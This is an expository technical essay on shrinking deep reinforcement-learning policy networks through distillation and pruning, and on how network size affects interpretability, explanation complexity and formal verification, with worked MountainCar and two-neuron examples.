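# Compressing Deep Reinforcement-Learning Policies for Interpretability and Formal Verification

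## Policy networks, ways to shrink them, and what it means to inspect or verify one

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to control something, such as a robot, an aircraft or a video game character. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The rule consists of thousands or millions of numerical weights tuned by an optimisation procedure rather than written by an engineer, so a person can learn very little from reading them about what the policy will do.

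Policy compression replaces such a network with a much smaller one that earns nearly the same reward. Engineers wanted small policies mainly because they run fast on cheap hardware. Another hope is that a small network will be easier for people to understand and for software to check. Researchers often take this for granted. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, remark in their introduction that smaller policies tend to be simpler and easier to interpret, then turn to how to train them. Whether the remark holds depends on what counts as small and what one wants to do with the policy afterwards.

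### How an agent learns a policy

Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard example called MountainCar, in which a car in a valley must reach a hilltop. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the actions are to push left, push right or do nothing. The reward is −1 for each step until the car arrives, and the episode fails after 200 steps. The engine is too weak for a direct climb, so a good policy first backs the car up the opposite slope to gather speed.

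The return is the total reward in an episode; in MountainCar, a return of −150 means the car took about 150 steps. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1.

In value-based training, the network learns Q(s, a), the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best-known algorithm is the deep Q-network, or DQN. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) describes how DQN stores past steps in a memory, samples from it, and moves the network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

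In policy-gradient training, the network outputs action probabilities directly, without first estimating values, and each update shifts the weights to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Actor-critic methods combine value estimation with policy-gradient training by using two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q, which determines the direction of the actor's updates. After training, only the actor has to run.

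### Three measures of size

The MountainCar policy that Dahlin and colleagues trained with DQN is small enough to count by hand. It has two inputs, a hidden layer of 24 neurons, another of 48, and three outputs, one for each action. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the bias. The hidden neurons are ReLUs, which output that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols:

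h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁), h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂), Q = W₃h₂ + b₃

This network has 72 hidden neurons, 24 in the first layer and 48 in the second. Counting weights and biases, the first hidden layer has 2 × 24 + 24 = 72 parameters, the second has 24 × 48 + 48 = 1,200, and the output layer has 48 × 3 + 3 = 147. The total is 1,419, of which 1,344 are weights. The network reached the hilltop in all 100 test episodes, with a mean return of −154.

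Suppose an engineer shrinks a policy network in one of two ways. The first is to set 90% of the weights to zero while leaving every neuron at least one incoming and one outgoing connection. The second is to build a new network with half as many neurons in each of the two hidden layers.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Non-zero parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 1,419 | 1,419 |
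| 90% of weights set to zero | 72 | 1,419 | 209 |
| Both hidden layers halved | 36 | 423 | 423 |

The sparse network has half as many non-zero parameters as the narrow one but twice as many neurons. The difference matters for verification because much of a verifier's work comes from ReLUs that may be on or off within the region it is checking, and zeroing weights does not by itself remove a ReLU. Sparse networks can also be large. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) deleted a fixed share of weights at random before training and found that this let them scale networks up further than they could with dense ones.

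These counts don't measure whether a person can read the result. Dahlin and colleagues also turned their MountainCar network into two kinds of decision tree. Their best "soft" tree, in which every branching point weighs all the inputs together and outputs a probability, needed 190 parameters. An ordinary tree of depth 7 needed 330, but each of its steps is easier to read because it compares only one input, position or velocity, with a threshold.

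### Distillation and pruning

Both main ways of shrinking a policy come from supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. In *Model compression*, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained one compact model to imitate an ensemble, because the most accurate classifiers were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, too large for a hearing aid or a handheld computer. They passed unlabelled data through the ensemble, recorded its outputs, and trained the small model on those outputs instead of true labels. According to Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, these small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

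Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method the name distillation, and explained why a teacher's outputs can be worth more than labels. A label records that a picture shows a BMW. A trained network also gives small probabilities to the wrong answers, and it rates "garbage truck" as far likelier than "carrot", which is information about how the teacher generalises. To bring those small numbers out, Hinton and colleagues divided the network's raw scores zᵢ by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

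qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature T flattens the output distribution. On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained without regularisation made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened outputs at a temperature of 20.

They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes, and most of these came from a single badly set bias. After they corrected it, the student misread only 14 threes. A student can thus learn much about cases it has never seen and still get them wrong for a trivial reason. This is a concern for policies because the student usually learns from situations the teacher happened to visit, and dangerous situations may be rare among them. Rusu and colleagues applied distillation to policies,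 where the teacher's outputs may be action values instead of probabilities and choosing what the student should imitate is a separate problem.

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, removed whole neurons. They defined a neuron's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it, and estimated that difference from a derivative to save computation. They then cut the least relevant neuron, retrained, and repeated. One of their stated purposes was to understand a network as a small set of rules. At about the same time Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, removed single weights. They estimated that deleting a weight u would raise the error by ½hu², where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. To delete a weight, they set it to zero and froze it there. In a digit-recognition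 network with 2,578 free parameters, they could delete about 1,500 with almost no loss of performance after retraining. They measured size by the number of non-zero parameters, and called that measure time-honoured but inexact.

The simpler rule of deleting the weights closest to zero did clearly worse in their experiment. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, reported that both this rule and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights. They too listed rule extraction among the possible benefits, though only "in some cases".

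### Why learning can take more capacity than acting

Training a small network from the start often fails, even when a network of that size can do the job. Mozer and Smolensky trained networks on a toy problem, a logical switch with six binary inputs. Networks with four hidden neurons failed to learn it in 17 of 100 runs. Networks that began with eight and were pruned to four never failed, so a four-neuron solution existed that training from a random start did not always find. Ba and Caruana concluded more generally that the complexity of a learned function is distinct from the size of the network best suited to learning it.

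Reinforcement learning adds further reasons to train a larger network than the final policy needs. Rusu and colleagues point out that a DQN passes through a long series of provisional policies before reaching a good one, and the same network has to represent each of them in turn. They also speculate that a large network learns faster from the rare episodes in which the agent happens to get a high return.

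In actor-critic methods, the actor can be much smaller than the critic. Mysore, El Mabsout and colleagues (2021), in *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor*, kept the critic large and trained actors with 77% fewer weights on average, and up to 97% fewer, without a significant loss of performance. Mastikhina and colleagues, however, found that performance fell on a set of simulated control tasks when they cut the actor to 32%, 5% or 1% of its usual weights and changed nothing else. In follow-up experiments, they traced much of the loss to the data used for training. A full-sized actor also did worse when it learned from a small actor's experience, and the smallest actor generally improved, on the tasks where shrinking had hurt most, when it learned from a full-sized actor's experience. Changing the critic to make its value estimates less pessimistic recovered much of the loss without enlarging the actor.

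Results on physical equipment are similar. *NFQ2.0* (Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller, 2025) modernises neural fitted Q-iteration, a training method from 2005, and tests it on a real cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. The original method used two hidden layers of 20 neurons and needed a lot of tuning. The paper instead recommends layers of 256, 256 and 100 neurons, and warns that much smaller networks can be harder to train and may produce significantly worse policies. Distillation and pruning both avoid this difficulty by training a large network first and then deriving a smaller one from it.

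### Inspecting, explaining and proving

"Easier to understand" covers at least two aims, and verification is a third. Someone who inspects the mechanism wants to know what the parts of the network compute and how they combine, such as which neurons in the MountainCar policy respond to velocity and how they affect the choice between left and right. Someone who wants an explanation of a single decision asks why the car pushed left at this moment, and may need an answer that covers only this state and nearby ones. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) distills a pendulum controller into a shallow decision tree and describes the gain in similar terms, as global and local interpretability. A person can answer the local question by following a single path from the tree's root to a leaf. How easily they can do that by hand is called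 simulatability, and it can be measured.

Verification requires neither kind of insight. A verifier proves that a stated property holds for every input in a region, or finds a counterexample, and it can do this for a network that no human understands. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) classify methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, whether they are step-wise or multi-step, and how strong a guarantee they give. Formal methods give guarantees that hold without exception, while probabilistic methods bound or estimate the likelihood of a violation. Step-wise methods examine one decision at a time, while multi-step methods follow the policy and its environment together over a whole trajectory, which is also called closed-loop verification. The survey's running example is a robot that steers by laser range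 readings and can go forward, left or right. The two formal properties below come from the survey; the probabilistic ones adapt the same task, with thresholds chosen for illustration.

| | Step-wise | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | With an obstacle straight ahead, the policy never picks "forward", whatever the sensor noise within a set bound | From every starting state in a given set, the robot never collides |
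| Probabilistic | Under random noise within that bound, the policy picks "forward" less than 0.1% of the time | From that set of starting states, at least 99% of runs avoid collision |

Formal step-wise verifiers work in one of two ways. Some search for an input that violates the property and return it as a counterexample if one exists. Others propagate bounds through the network layer by layer to enclose every output that the input region could produce. If the enclosure contains no unsafe outputs, the property holds. If it does contain some, the bounds may be too loose, so the verifier splits the region and tries again on each piece. The number of pieces can explode, for reasons formalized in complexity theory.

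Probabilistic verification can be much faster than exact verification. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for finding all the inputs on which a network acts unsafely. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

Step-wise guarantees are the most mature kind, but a policy can be robust at every step and still crash because small errors build up over a long run. In MountainCar, the most important property is arrival within 200 steps, which depends on the whole sequence of decisions, and the correct policy would violate a step-wise rule such as "always push towards the goal". Multi-step verification can express properties like timely arrival, but it needs a model of the environment as well as the network, and compressing the policy shrinks only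 the network.

### Replacing the original or explaining it

A smaller policy can replace the original. Its own performance and safety are then what matter, and any proof about it applies to the system in use. In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) produced policies that could serve as such replacements. They divided the state space into regions and fitted a linear rule in each. The resulting policies matched or slightly outperformed the neural network on a gridworld and a classic control task.

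Alternatively, the original policy remains in use and the small policy serves to explain it. A student that outperforms its teacher is then a warning sign, because it must be behaving differently. The relevant measure is fidelity, the degree to which student and teacher agree over a stated set of situations. Dahlin and colleagues measured it in MountainCar by counting how often both policies chose the same action on a 100 by 100 grid of states. Their ordinary decision trees matched the teacher's return by depth 7, but agreement with the teacher was still rising at depth 9, so return alone would not have revealed the remaining disagreements.

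A student policy can be too large for either use. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) notes that the usual stand-ins, trees and sets of rules, tend to grow until they are hard to read. One response is to trim the student further and accept some disagreement with the original policy. Mozer and Smolensky wrote that, for the purpose of understanding, one may prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is always right. In one of their examples, a network had learned a rule with one neuron and its single exception with another. Removing the less relevant neuron would have left a rule that covered 15 of the 16 cases. That rule summarizes the network quite well, but as a replacement it would be wrong every time the exception came up.

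## What complexity theory says about network size

A person can check a rule with 16 cases by trying them all, but a policy that reads continuous measurements has infinitely many possible inputs, so a verifier has to reason about whole regions of them at once. Complexity theory studies how fast that work grows with the size of the problem. It gives the most general argument for shrinking a policy before verifying it, but it also shows that some kinds of shrinking are not guaranteed to make verification easier.

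### Why verification is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that the following problem is NP-complete: given a ReLU network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, decide whether any allowed input produces an output that meets the output constraints. If the output constraints describe unsafe behaviour, such an input is a counterexample. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

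The proof turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some setting of true/false variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or c" then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. The network adds up these expressions for all m clauses, so the formula has a solution exactly when some input of zeros and ones gives a total of m. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

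Real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the proof must rule out. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the device meant to do this in the original proof excludes nothing. They replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the evidence, without showing that the number of digits needed to write it is polynomial in the size of the problem. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input or rule one out in polynomial time.

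### How a complete verifier works

A complete verifier, one that always reaches an answer if it has enough time, searches these on/off patterns. It first computes bounds on each neuron's input over the region. A ReLU whose input is never positive is always off, and one whose input is never negative is always on. Either way it behaves as a linear function and does not need to be split. The verifier picks one of the remaining ReLUs, which are called unstable, and splits the problem into two, one for each state of the ReLU, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. It then tightens the bounds in each branch, discards any branch that cannot contain a counterexample, and keeps splitting the others until only linear problems remain. With n unstable ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ cases.

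A network with two neurons is enough to show the procedure. Let both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 3), y = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 2. Two ReLUs give four on/off patterns. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron's input by combining the extreme values of its terms:

| Neuron | Lowest input | Highest input | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
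| h₁ | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | unstable |
| h₂ | −1 − 1 − 3 = −5 | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 | always off |

Since h₂ is always off, only two of the four patterns remain, and y equals h₁. When h₁ is on, y is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2, and when h₁ is off, y is 0. The property therefore holds, and y reaches 2 when both inputs are 1. A verifier would not need to split, because h₁ is already bounded above by 2. For the stricter property that y never exceeds 1.5, the bounds are inconclusive, and the verifier finds the counterexample (1, 1) in the "on" branch.

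An engineer can also delete h₂ without changing any output in this region. Outside it, outputs can change. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −2, for example, the original network outputs −1 and the pruned one outputs 1. Deleting h₂ saves the verifier no splits because it had already found h₂ to be stable. Removing a single weight may not help either. Cutting the connection from x₂ to h₁ changes the network's output but leaves h₁ unstable, because its remaining input, x₁, still ranges from −1 to 1. To reduce the number of cases, compression has to remove unstable neurons or make them stable.

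In a deep network, proving that a neuron is safe to delete can be as hard as verification. The neuron's input is computed by all the layers before it, and proving that this input never becomes positive is a verification problem.

### The worst case and the usual case

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of a given size, so it does not predict how long a verifier will take on a particular policy. Katz and colleagues tested their Reluplex algorithm on aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs each, which have about 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. To postpone splitting, Reluplex starts from values that may break some of the ReLU equations, repairs those equations one at a time, and splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds had often settled all the others. One property took 1,522,384 splits over 41 networks, about 37,000 per network, and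 the tool ran out of time on four more. Postponing the splits still leaves an exponential worst case, as *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out.

The same experiments showed that much of the difficulty comes from case splitting. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. It quickly solved the three that needed no case splits and timed out on the five that did.

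### Which kinds of shrinking help

Sälzer and Lange proved that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs and weights the network has. This is because k ReLUs have at most 2ᵏ on/off patterns, and each pattern gives a linear problem. This result is the clearest theoretical support for policies with few neurons. Halving both hidden layers of the MountainCar network, from 72 neurons to 36 in total, cuts the maximum number of patterns from about 5 × 10²¹ to about 7 × 10¹⁰.

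Other restrictions leave the problem NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for networks in which every neuron has at most two non-zero incoming weights, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). A pruned network can therefore be about as sparse as is useful and still belong to a class with hard cases. Sparsity may make a particular network easier to verify, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

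The figure 2ⁿ is often far too high, because many patterns cannot occur. Each of the 24 neurons in MountainCar's first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of position and velocity. Twenty-four lines cut a plane into at most 301 pieces, compared with 16.8 million conceivable patterns. More generally, if a network has d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of its linear pieces grows no faster than

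n^((ℓ−1)d)

For MountainCar, with two inputs and two hidden layers of at most 48 neurons, this is 48⁴, or about 5.3 million, ignoring constant factors. Halving the width of both layers divides this number by 16. With eight inputs instead of two, the exponent would rise from 4 to 16.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that going through the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. They also showed that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm has a running time in which the number of inputs, d, affects only a multiplying factor while the power of the network's size stays fixed. This is true even for one hidden layer, and each additional layer moves the problem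 up to a harder class. If depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

Cutting width therefore reduces the base of the formula, and cutting depth reduces the exponent. A student policy normally observes the same things as its teacher, so distillation leaves d unchanged.

### Loose bounds, steep outputs and long horizons

The number of unstable neurons depends partly on how well the verifier computes its bounds. Add a third neuron to the two-neuron example:

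h₃ = ReLU(h₁ − x₁ − 2)

The neuron h₃ is always off. When h₁ is on, h₁ − x₁ equals x₂, and when h₁ is off, it equals −x₁. Neither can exceed 1, so the input of h₃ is at most −1. Interval arithmetic still marks h₃ as unstable because it treats h₁ and x₁ as unrelated. Given that h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₁ between −1 and 1, it bounds the input of h₃ between −3 and 1. Such errors can accumulate from layer to layer, so a deep, narrow network may look less stable to a verifier than a shallow one with more neurons.

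A network's steepness also affects how hard it is to verify. The Lipschitz constant L bounds how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, measured here by the largest change in any single input. If a property holds at a point with margin m, it also holds at every input within m/L of that point. Covering all inputs between −1 and 1 this way takes about (L/m)ᵈ boxes, where d is the number of inputs. With L = 10 and m = 0.5, that is 400 boxes for two inputs and 25.6 billion for eight. The number of neurons does not appear in the formula, so a small student with large weights can be harder to verify by this method than a large, smooth teacher.

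Froese and colleagues showed that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that with two or more hidden layers even approximating it is NP-hard. They also showed that one version of the constant can be computed in polynomial time for input-convex networks, whose structure ensures that the output is a convex function of the input. This restriction is severe, because a convex function can never rise and then fall.

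The difficulty of closed-loop verification also depends on the time horizon. A common method computes a region that encloses every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that region as the starting point for the next. Marzari and colleagues note that these regions include more and more unreachable states as the number of steps grows, and that splitting the regions to control this error limits how far the method can scale. A smaller policy means less computation at each step but does not reduce the number of steps.

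### Explanations as computational problems

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied the same kind of analysis to explanations. They treated a model as more interpretable if a computer needs less work to answer questions about its decisions. Their models take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no output, like a robot that reads a row of on/off sensors and either drives or stops. They studied four questions:

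- Minimum change: can flipping at most k sensor readings change the decision?
- Minimum sufficient reason: do some k or fewer of the current readings guarantee the decision, whatever the others are?
- Checking a sufficient reason: does a given set of readings guarantee the decision?
- Counting completions: with some readings fixed, how many settings of the others lead to "drive"?

The comparison covers three kinds of model: perceptrons, free binary decision diagrams and multilayer ReLU networks. A perceptron is a linear model that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a generalised decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and which tests each input at most once on any path.

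| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class coNP mirrors NP, but its problems have quickly checkable evidence for a "no" answer. Here, that evidence is a setting of the other sensors that changes the decision. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that researchers believe would remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P is the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

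The first three questions are easy to answer for perceptrons because a computer can rank the inputs by how strongly each one supports the current decision. To find a minimum change, it flips the k inputs that support the decision most and checks whether the decision changes. Counting is harder, but Barceló and colleagues showed that a computer can approximate the count efficiently for perceptrons, though not for multilayer networks under standard assumptions. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees.

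These results depend on the type of model, so a ReLU policy stays in the last column of the table even if its layers are halved. Distilling it into a decision tree moves it to the first column, but "polynomial" there means polynomial in the size of the tree, which can be far larger than the network. Suppose a policy must act when an odd number of its 20 sensors are on. A ReLU network can do this with about 20 hidden neurons, but a decision tree has to test every sensor on every path and needs over a million leaves.

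Barceló and colleagues found one advantage for shallower networks. Ordinary complexity classes do not show this advantage, because all the hardness results for networks already hold with a few layers. Using a finer scale, they showed that the minimum-change question is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided that the weights have few digits and a standard conjecture about the scale is true. The theorem does not separate networks that are closer in depth, such as those with three and four layers.

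Their measure describes the worst case, and they do not present it as the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers tie to human judgement. A policy with 10 on/off sensors has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a computer can answer all four questions by trying every input, whatever the policy's class. The theory also ranks models differently from how a reader might. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) cites Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier for a person to read than a deep tree.

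*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the framework from single decisions to a model's overall logic. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, the parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate that search with provable guarantees. Any such guarantee faces the same difficulty as deleting neurons, because proving that a circuit reproduces the full network's output throughout a region requires solving a verification problem.

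### Explaining several decisions at once

A policy's decisions depend on one another, because each action affects what the agent observes next. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extended sufficient reasons to runs of k steps. Their explanation is a set of sensor readings from those steps that, when fixed, guarantees the same k actions whatever the other readings are, as long as each state can follow from the one before. An explanation is minimal if none of its readings can be removed, and minimum if no other explanation is smaller. In their three-input toy network, the first two inputs form a minimal explanation, but the third alone is the minimum explanation.

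They compared four ways of finding such explanations, all of which rely on a verifier:

1. Copy the network k times, link the copies with the rules of the environment, and explain the result as if it were one large network.
2. Explain each step separately and join the results. This is fast but wasteful, because a reading fixed at one step may already determine a reading at the next.
3. Work forwards, freeing readings at one step while keeping all later readings fixed. Only the current action can then be the first to change, so each query needs just one copy of the network.
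4. Look for small sets of readings whose alteration could change an action, and trace backwards to see whether the earlier steps allow that alteration. The smallest set that includes at least one reading from each of these is a minimum explanation.

One test used an agent that moves on a grid, controlled by a network with eight inputs and two hidden layers of eight neurons. Bassan and colleagues allowed three hours for each step in the run. Each method's average below covers only the runs that method finished, so the averages come from different sets of runs.

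| Search for a minimum explanation | Average time | Average size | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the network k times | 405 s | 14 readings | 29.8% |
| 2. Each step separately (minimum not guaranteed) | 4 s | 35 readings | 98.3% |
| 3. Forwards | 1,396 s | 7 readings | 17.9% |
| 4. Backwards | 39 s | 7 readings | 99.7% |

The grid policy has only 16 hidden neurons, yet the first method failed on about 70% of the runs. The longest runs had 14 steps, and copying the network once per step turns 16 neurons into 224. For a second policy, which steers a TurtleBot robot with 64 hidden neurons, eight steps give 512. These results show that explaining even a tiny network can take a lot of computation when the horizon is long, and that a better search can avoid much of it. Bassan and colleagues did not vary network size, so their results do not show how much a smaller policy would have helped.

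The explanations can be short. In one eight-step run on the grid, the agent received 64 readings, and five were enough to force the whole path. These were some of its location readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step. Bassan and colleagues also tried LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that estimate which inputs mattered but do not prove it. When limited to the same number of readings, both methods often chose sets that did not force the actions, and they became much less accurate as the runs grew longer.

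## What a result about the smaller policy proves about the original

Because a small policy takes less computation to check than the original, an engineer may verify the small one while the original stays in use. The implications for the original depend on whether the verifier returns a counterexample or a proof.

If a verifier finds a counterexample for the smaller policy, the engineer can run the original on the same input to see whether it fails there too. A proof is harder to transfer because it covers infinitely many inputs, and the original could differ from the smaller policy on any of them. The engineer therefore needs a bound on how far the two policies' outputs can differ that holds on every input the proof covers.

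### From a gap in scores to the same action

Take a policy that scores every action and picks the highest, as the MountainCar network does. Write g for the student's scores and f for the original's, and suppose that no score differs by more than t anywhere in a region. In the worst case for action a against action b, the original scores a lower by t and b higher by t, so

f(a) − f(b) ≥ (g(a) − t) − (g(b) + t) = g(a) − g(b) − 2t

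If the student prefers a to every other action by more than 2t throughout the region, the original also picks a there.

Suppose the student scores "left" at 1.4, "right" at 0.5 and "do nothing" lower still, so its gap is 0.9. With t = 0.3, the original's gap is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so it pushes left too. With t = 0.5, the original's gap could be as low as −0.1, so the student's scores don't determine which action the original takes. The original might score "left" at 0.9 and "right" at 1.0 and push right, or it might match the student exactly and push left.

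*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for pruned classifiers. The paper uses special hardware that searches over on/off variables to verify networks, and pruning helps because the hardware can hold only a few variables. The margin is the lowest value, over a region of inputs, of the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If the pruned network's margin is provably above 2t, the original classifies every input in the region correctly. If it is provably −2t or lower, the original misclassifies at least one input in the region. Between those values, the theorem doesn't determine whether the original is correct throughout the region. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action is a classifier of states, so the theorem also applies to it, with the required action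 as the correct class. The paper's experiments do not test the transfer of results from the pruned network to the original.

The argument fails wherever the student switches between actions. A ReLU network's scores change continuously, so any path from a state where the student pushes left to one where it pushes right contains a state where the two top scores tie. Close to that state the gap is below 2t, however small t is. An engineer can still transfer a property such as "never picks 'forward' here" to the original if some other action always scores more than 2t higher than "forward". But this argument cannot show that the two policies act identically everywhere, so a closed-loop proof has to allow for either action near each switch.

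If the network outputs the action itself, such as a motor torque, the proof needs a margin of t instead of 2t. To show that the original's torque never exceeds 2, the engineer proves that the student's never exceeds 2 − t.

For scored actions, 2t can be much too pessimistic. Adding the same constant to every score changes neither the decisions nor the probabilities computed from the scores. A student trained to match its teacher's probabilities could therefore have a large t and still act exactly like the teacher. Directly bounding the change in the gap between two actions' scores avoids this problem.

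### Bounding the difference between two networks

An engineer can use a verifier to check that, when the original and the student receive the same input, no score differs by more than t anywhere in the region. Testing can't establish this, because the largest difference in a sample may be smaller than the largest difference in the region. But the verifier's query includes both networks, so it has more ReLUs than verifying the original alone, which the engineer hoped to avoid. The query makes sense mainly when one bound will serve for many properties.

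A formula is cheaper. Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, bounds how far a controller's output can move when pruning changes one layer's weight matrix:

change in output ≤ A × D × M

A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector. D is the spectral norm of the change to the pruned layer's matrix. A is the product of the later layers' norms and measures how much those layers can amplify the change. M is the largest signal that can reach the pruned layer. It starts as the length of the input vector, and each earlier layer multiplies it by that layer's norm and adds the length of its bias vector.

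The result assumes that each neuron's activation function outputs zero at zero and never has a slope steeper than 1, which is true of ReLUs. The proof does not depend on how the engineer chose the weights to remove, so it covers any change to a single layer. Retraining after pruning usually changes every layer, in which case the single-layer bound no longer applies.

The earlier two-neuron network shows how loose the bound can be. Its output is y = h₁ − h₂, and deleting the weight from h₂ to the output changes nothing while both inputs lie between −1 and 1. In the formula, D is 1, and A is 1 because no layer follows. The input vector has length at most √2, the first layer's norm is √2 and its bias vector has length 3, so M is √2 × √2 + 3 = 5. The formula therefore bounds the change in the output by 5, although y only ranges from 0 to 2.

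Depth loosens the bound further because the layers' norms multiply. If each of five other layers can double a signal, they contribute a factor of 32, even if no real input is doubled by all five. Shamrai reports no experiments, so it is unknown how loose the bound is on working controllers. The bound also covers only the action at a single step, not where the system ends up after many steps.

Shamrai extends the result to several pruned layers by adding the single-layer bounds, all computed from the unpruned norms, but this extension is wrong. If an input of 1 passes through two weights of 1, the output is 1. Changing both weights to 2 raises the output to 4, a difference of 3, but the formula gives a bound of only 2 because it leaves out how the second change amplifies the first. The example is relevant to pruning because some second-order methods adjust the surviving weights as they delete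 others.

Li and colleagues avoid the error by using the changed norms for the later layers, and their formula gives exactly 3 here. They also replace M with a bound on the signals that can occur in the region being checked. For the two-neuron network, this lowers the allowed change from 5 to 2. The true value is zero, but getting that result requires checking the deleted neuron itself.

### Removing neurons that provably do not matter

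Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, delete only neurons that they can prove redundant. They distinguish four kinds:

- A phase-redundant neuron is always on or always off, so a linear function can replace it exactly.
- A forward-redundant neuron does switch, but later layers cancel its effect before it reaches the output.
- A result-preserving neuron affects the scores but never changes which one is highest. For example, it may only add to the score of an action that already wins.
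- A relaxed-redundant neuron is close enough to a straight line that replacing it causes an error below a chosen threshold.

For the last kind, if a ReLU's input ranges from −l to u, the best straight-line approximation is off by at most l·u / (2(l + u)). Neuron h₁ in the two-neuron network has inputs from −2 to 2, so its maximum error is 0.5. If its inputs ranged from −0.1 to 2, the maximum error would be about 0.05.

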